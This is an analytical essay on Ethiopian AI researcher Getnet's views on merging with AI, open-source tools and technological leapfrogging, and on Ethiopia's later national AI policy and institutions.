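The fullest version of the merging argument is in the 2020 profile *These Tools Not Only Have The Power To Disrupt*, mostly in Lewton's paraphrase. Getnet argues that technology improves exponentially, so machine intelligence will eventually equal and then surpass the human mind, and people could lose control of the machines they built. He thinks people would do better to merge with advanced AI than to compete against it, and that merging would also let them evolve beyond their present mental and physical limits. He regards the merger as inevitable and necessary. If it is inevitable, there is little point in recommending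 it, so his advice is mainly about how people should merge.

Merging probably would not keep people in control. Lewton compares it to older ways of extending the mind and body, such as telescopes and smartphones, but a telescope's owner decides where to point it. If an implant advised its wearer on every decision and was right far more often than the wearer, the wearer would have good reason to follow it every time and would soon decide very little. If the implant had its own aims, people would have the machine they feared losing control of inside their heads. If it had no aims, whoever wrote its software updates would gain much of the control.

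Merging also would not stop a company from building an AI with no human part, which would probably be faster because it would not have to wait for a brain. So merging is safe only if engineers already know how to make advanced AI do what people want, which is most of the original problem.

Getnet has said different things about what would survive the change. In May 2018, while looking at the skeleton of the early hominid Lucy in the National Museum, he told Undark that "Homo sapiens-type people" would probably not exist in 10 or 20 years. He said the biological species would slowly give way to a "fully synthetic" one, and that perception, memory, emotion, intelligence and dreams, everything people value now, "will not be there". Two years later he told Lewton that he wanted religion, culture, families, and whatever makes people laugh or cry to remain "whether or not we exist digitally".

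One of these is a prediction and the other a hope, so he could have meant both. But they are hard to reconcile, because nobody can keep what makes them cry after losing emotion. He may have changed his mind between the interviews or been thinking aloud in the museum. Neither article explains how he would preserve these values, and people disagree about them. Goertzel thought in 2012 that many Ethiopians saw human-level AI as contrary to an order given by God. People who believe that could hardly merge with a machine and keep their religion unchanged.

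In the same Undark article, Betelhem Dessie described a different future, in which people remain human. She suggested that if robots did the work, people would have more time for one another and could "really experience what being human is".

The 2018 forecast covers 2028 to 2038, so it cannot be judged yet. Its dates are earlier than Kurzweil's 2045, and its claim is stronger, since machines could surpass people without people disappearing. For it to come true by May 2028, more than eight billion people would have to change or die within a year and a half. It is also unlikely to come true by 2038, because the merger would have to include everyone who could not afford it or did not want it. Getnet may not have meant the forecast literally. In September 2018 Africanews reported that he had no doubt robots would walk the streets alongside humans in 20 years, which implies that humans would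 still exist.

Other dates that appear beside his name are not clearly his. The 2013 article in Zoma forecasts fully developed AI within two decades, but this is the narration of its writer, Tseagye, who based the forecast on computing capacity doubling every 14 months. Capacity would grow about 145,000-fold in 20 years at that rate, but he doesn't explain why that would be enough. The same article includes Goertzel's shorter forecast that the world would solve AI "within this decade". Getnet himself gave no date. He compared the Singularity to the Moon landing, which was science fiction until it happened, and said that Africans should prepare for it. Koba's profile attributes a description of Kurzweil's prediction for 2045 to Getnet, but the words are Lewton's narration, which Koba mistakenly put inside a quotation.

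### Open tools

Getnet was also worried about who would control AI. He told Lewton in 2020 that if a few governments, companies or other groups held the knowledge, the rest of the world would depend on them, and those few would decide whether to use it well or badly. He proposed making digital tools open source and teaching people to use them. He trusted that "humanity's cumulative positive attitude" would prevail if enough people were involved. Many of his programmers contributed to OpenCog.

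In the same interview he called technology "the devil's sword", with which "you can cut onions or you can cut people". It makes sense to let everyone have a knife, because most people want to cut onions and one person with a knife can hurt only a few others before somebody intervenes. This reasoning works less well for powerful AI. A thousand people who use AI to write honest emails do nothing to stop one who uses it to defraud large numbers of pensioners. Getnet himself said these tools could easily eliminate everything humanity values. If he is right, very few malicious users would be enough to do that, and everyone else's good intentions would not protect people who had no defence.

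The best recent evidence is about open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone with a suitable computer can run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviews the risks of general-purpose AI. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of the advisory panel. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the review found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Users can also get round these models' safeguards more easily, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close an account, but once the model is on someone else's computer, the company can do neither and cannot recall the copy.

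Openness does bring the benefit Getnet wanted. NTU (2024), an article from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, argues that closed, centralised AI tends to exclude Africans because of weak infrastructure, while local and open-source AI gives them more opportunity to take part. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched the best closed models with its open-weight model in 2025. A programmer in Addis Ababa could therefore use a model near the best available without depending on an American company, but a criminal could use the same model.

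The case for openness depends on what the tool can do. Sharing OpenCog's tools in 2020 was sensible because they could probably do little harm, but sharing an AGI in the same way would be much more dangerous. Teaching is easier to defend, because a school can teach programming and machine learning without anyone publishing the most capable models. Hruy Tsegaye, the company's writer, comes closer to this position in an article listed in *iCog Labs Articles*, where he calls for checks and balances on the development of superintelligent AI. Getnet may or may not share his view.

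Open code might also spread power less than Getnet hoped. He told Undark that anyone with a laptop, a brain and an internet connection could do AI. But he complained that Google, Facebook, Russia and China were investing "a million billion dollars" while his lab had about a hundred thousand. Labs that use free software still have to pay for computing power, and Humeau lists a shortage of computing power among Ethiopia's main obstacles. Large technology companies also control much of the data. Renata Avila, then at the World Wide Web Foundation, a group that campaigned for an open internet, called this "digital colonialism" and wanted local people to build AI in their own languages.

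Governments can also download open tools. In 2017 the foundation reported that Ethiopia's intelligence services were using machine intelligence to break encryption and find patterns in social media posts that could identify dissidents.

### Skipping the factory

Since at least 2013, Getnet has argued for leapfrogging, which means adopting the newest technology without going through the older ones. He told Tseagye that year that a nation's future would depend on whether it could build high technology into every part of its economy, including farming. In 2015, in Karas-Delcourt's translation, he pointed out that Africans had used smartphones to get online without first buying computers. If Africa had to go through every stage that the developed countries did, he asked, "when will we catch up, then?"

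By 2018 automation had given Getnet another reason to think Ethiopia "should not start from steam and railways." South Korea, Taiwan and several of their neighbours had developed by moving workers from farms to factories and later to offices, and Ethiopia's government was encouraging manufacturing too. But according to Undark, the consultancy McKinsey predicted that AI, robotics and digitisation could displace up to 30% of the world's workers by 2030. A country that spent those years building factories might finish just as machines took over the jobs.

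Smartphones are a favourable example because a mobile network can replace telephone lines, whereas AI needs power stations and internet cables and so cannot replace them. The AI industry is also unlikely to employ as many people as factories do. iCog Labs had 154 employees before the pandemic, in a country of about 100 million people.

A more basic objection among many Ethiopians is that the country should deal with poverty first. Getnet heard this from his relatives in 2015, and in 2020 he told Lewton that most people did not think a company like iCog Labs should exist in Ethiopia. His critics put food, clean water and health care ahead of advanced technology. Worth warned that leapfrogging would end as "hubris" unless basic human conditions improved, and said that health, education, political representation and labour rights, among other things, needed rapid progress. Tsegaye, too, opens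 a chapter on African technology by conceding that poverty is probably the continent's most urgent question.

Getnet said in 2015 that AI may seem far from African realities but can improve living conditions if people use it in daily life. In 2020 he agreed that the government must invest in essential infrastructure, and said that AI could also help solve poverty and inequality. Lewton describes Getnet's longer-term hope as an "abundance economy" in which intelligent robots create enormous wealth, and acknowledges that this may be utopian.

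This is a convincing defence of iCog Labs. The company received no state support in 2015 and earned its income from foreign customers, so closing it would not have paid for any wells. The objection is stronger against public spending on AI, because money a government spends on AI is not available for other needs. AI also solves only part of most problems. A program on a phone might have recognised the illnesses that killed two of Getnet's sisters, but someone would still have had to supply the medicines.

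J.P. Singh, a professor of culture and political economy at the University of Edinburgh, was more sympathetic to leapfrogging. He told Undark that information technology spreads much faster than industrial technology did and gives developing countries a real opportunity. But he cautioned that political institutions have to catch up with every technological revolution.

In *Ethiopia's tech startups are ready to run the world*, Dahir described Getnet in his office on 11 June 2019, wondering why his laptop would not connect. The authorities had cut off the internet nationwide to stop students cheating in national exams, days after promising at a technology expo to help start-ups. Ethiopia had shut down the internet at least twice a year since 2015, and the monitoring group NetBlocks put the cost at over $4.4 million a day. Getnet said the disruption made clients in Canada, Hong Kong, Japan and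 the United States lose trust in his company. He also thought it strengthened the impression that Ethiopian technology survived "by donation, by funding, not by doing".

### From luxury to national policy

In 2018 Getnet complained to Undark that officials thought advanced technologies were "a luxury". By September he was more hopeful. Prime Minister Abiy had a background in information technology, and Getnet told Africanews that he expected things to change within three years at most. The lab could already get a connection twice as fast. But the investment office still had no category for software developers or exporters, so they received no incentives. Nobody in Ethiopia could put a value on software either, which made it hard for young developers to get loans or investors. Getnet wanted the government to fix these problems. He had also told Le Monde in 2015 that children should learn programming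 from an early age.

The government has since made AI a national priority. It founded the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute in 2020 to develop AI systems and help shape policy, and completed a national AI policy in 2024. In May 2025 the institute's director general, Worku Gachena, said that Africa now understood AI was "not a future luxury", according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Delivers On AI Potential, Paving the Way for African Innovation* (2025). Worku wants Ethiopia to be Africa's leading centre for AI research by 2030, although Humeau gives the policy's target as 2035. State researchers have also taken up Getnet's favourite argument. AHRI's *AI for Ethiopia's Health Future* presents AI as a way of "leapfrogging traditional infrastructure hurdles" in health care.

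On 16 February 2026 the institute, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and Addis Ababa University opened the AI UniPod, a centre for research and new companies, at the institute's headquarters. It has laboratories, robotics equipment and high-performance computers, according to UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (2026). In July Ethiopia became one of 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026).

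The government is also setting up the Medemer University of Artificial Intelligence, an autonomous public institution. Romero Rams (2026), in *Etiopía aspira a convertirse en centro de investigación IA de África*, reported in November that 51 start-up founders from 12 African countries had come to the UniPod for a ten-day course. None of these announcements credits Getnet, and many other governments took up AI in the same years, so his influence on the change is unknown.

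Foreign donors still pay for much of it. UNDP provided the UniPod's computers, software and furniture, and Japan contributes about $1 million a year to AI and digital innovation in Africa, including the course for founders. Private companies remain short of money. Humeau reports that Ethiopia ranked 115th of 133 countries for investment in 2024, while Kenya ranked 31st. Start-ups had raised an average of only $240,000. Humeau says the state mostly drives AI in Ethiopia, whereas private companies led its growth in Kenya and Nigeria.

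This is some of what Getnet asked for in 2018, but it does not address his worry about concentrated power, because he counted governments among the groups that might hold too much knowledge. At a Russia–Africa summit in October 2026, Abiy said that African researchers should be able to build tools in their own languages and that "our institutions should decide how those tools use our data", according to allAfrica's *PM Abiy Invites Russian Institutions to Partner With Ethiopia's AI University* (2026). That would reduce Ethiopia's dependence on foreign companies but could leave Ethiopians more dependent on their own state. A 2024 data protection law gives people rights over their personal data. But by Worku's account, the government tried out AI before regulating it, and law enforcement was among the first uses.
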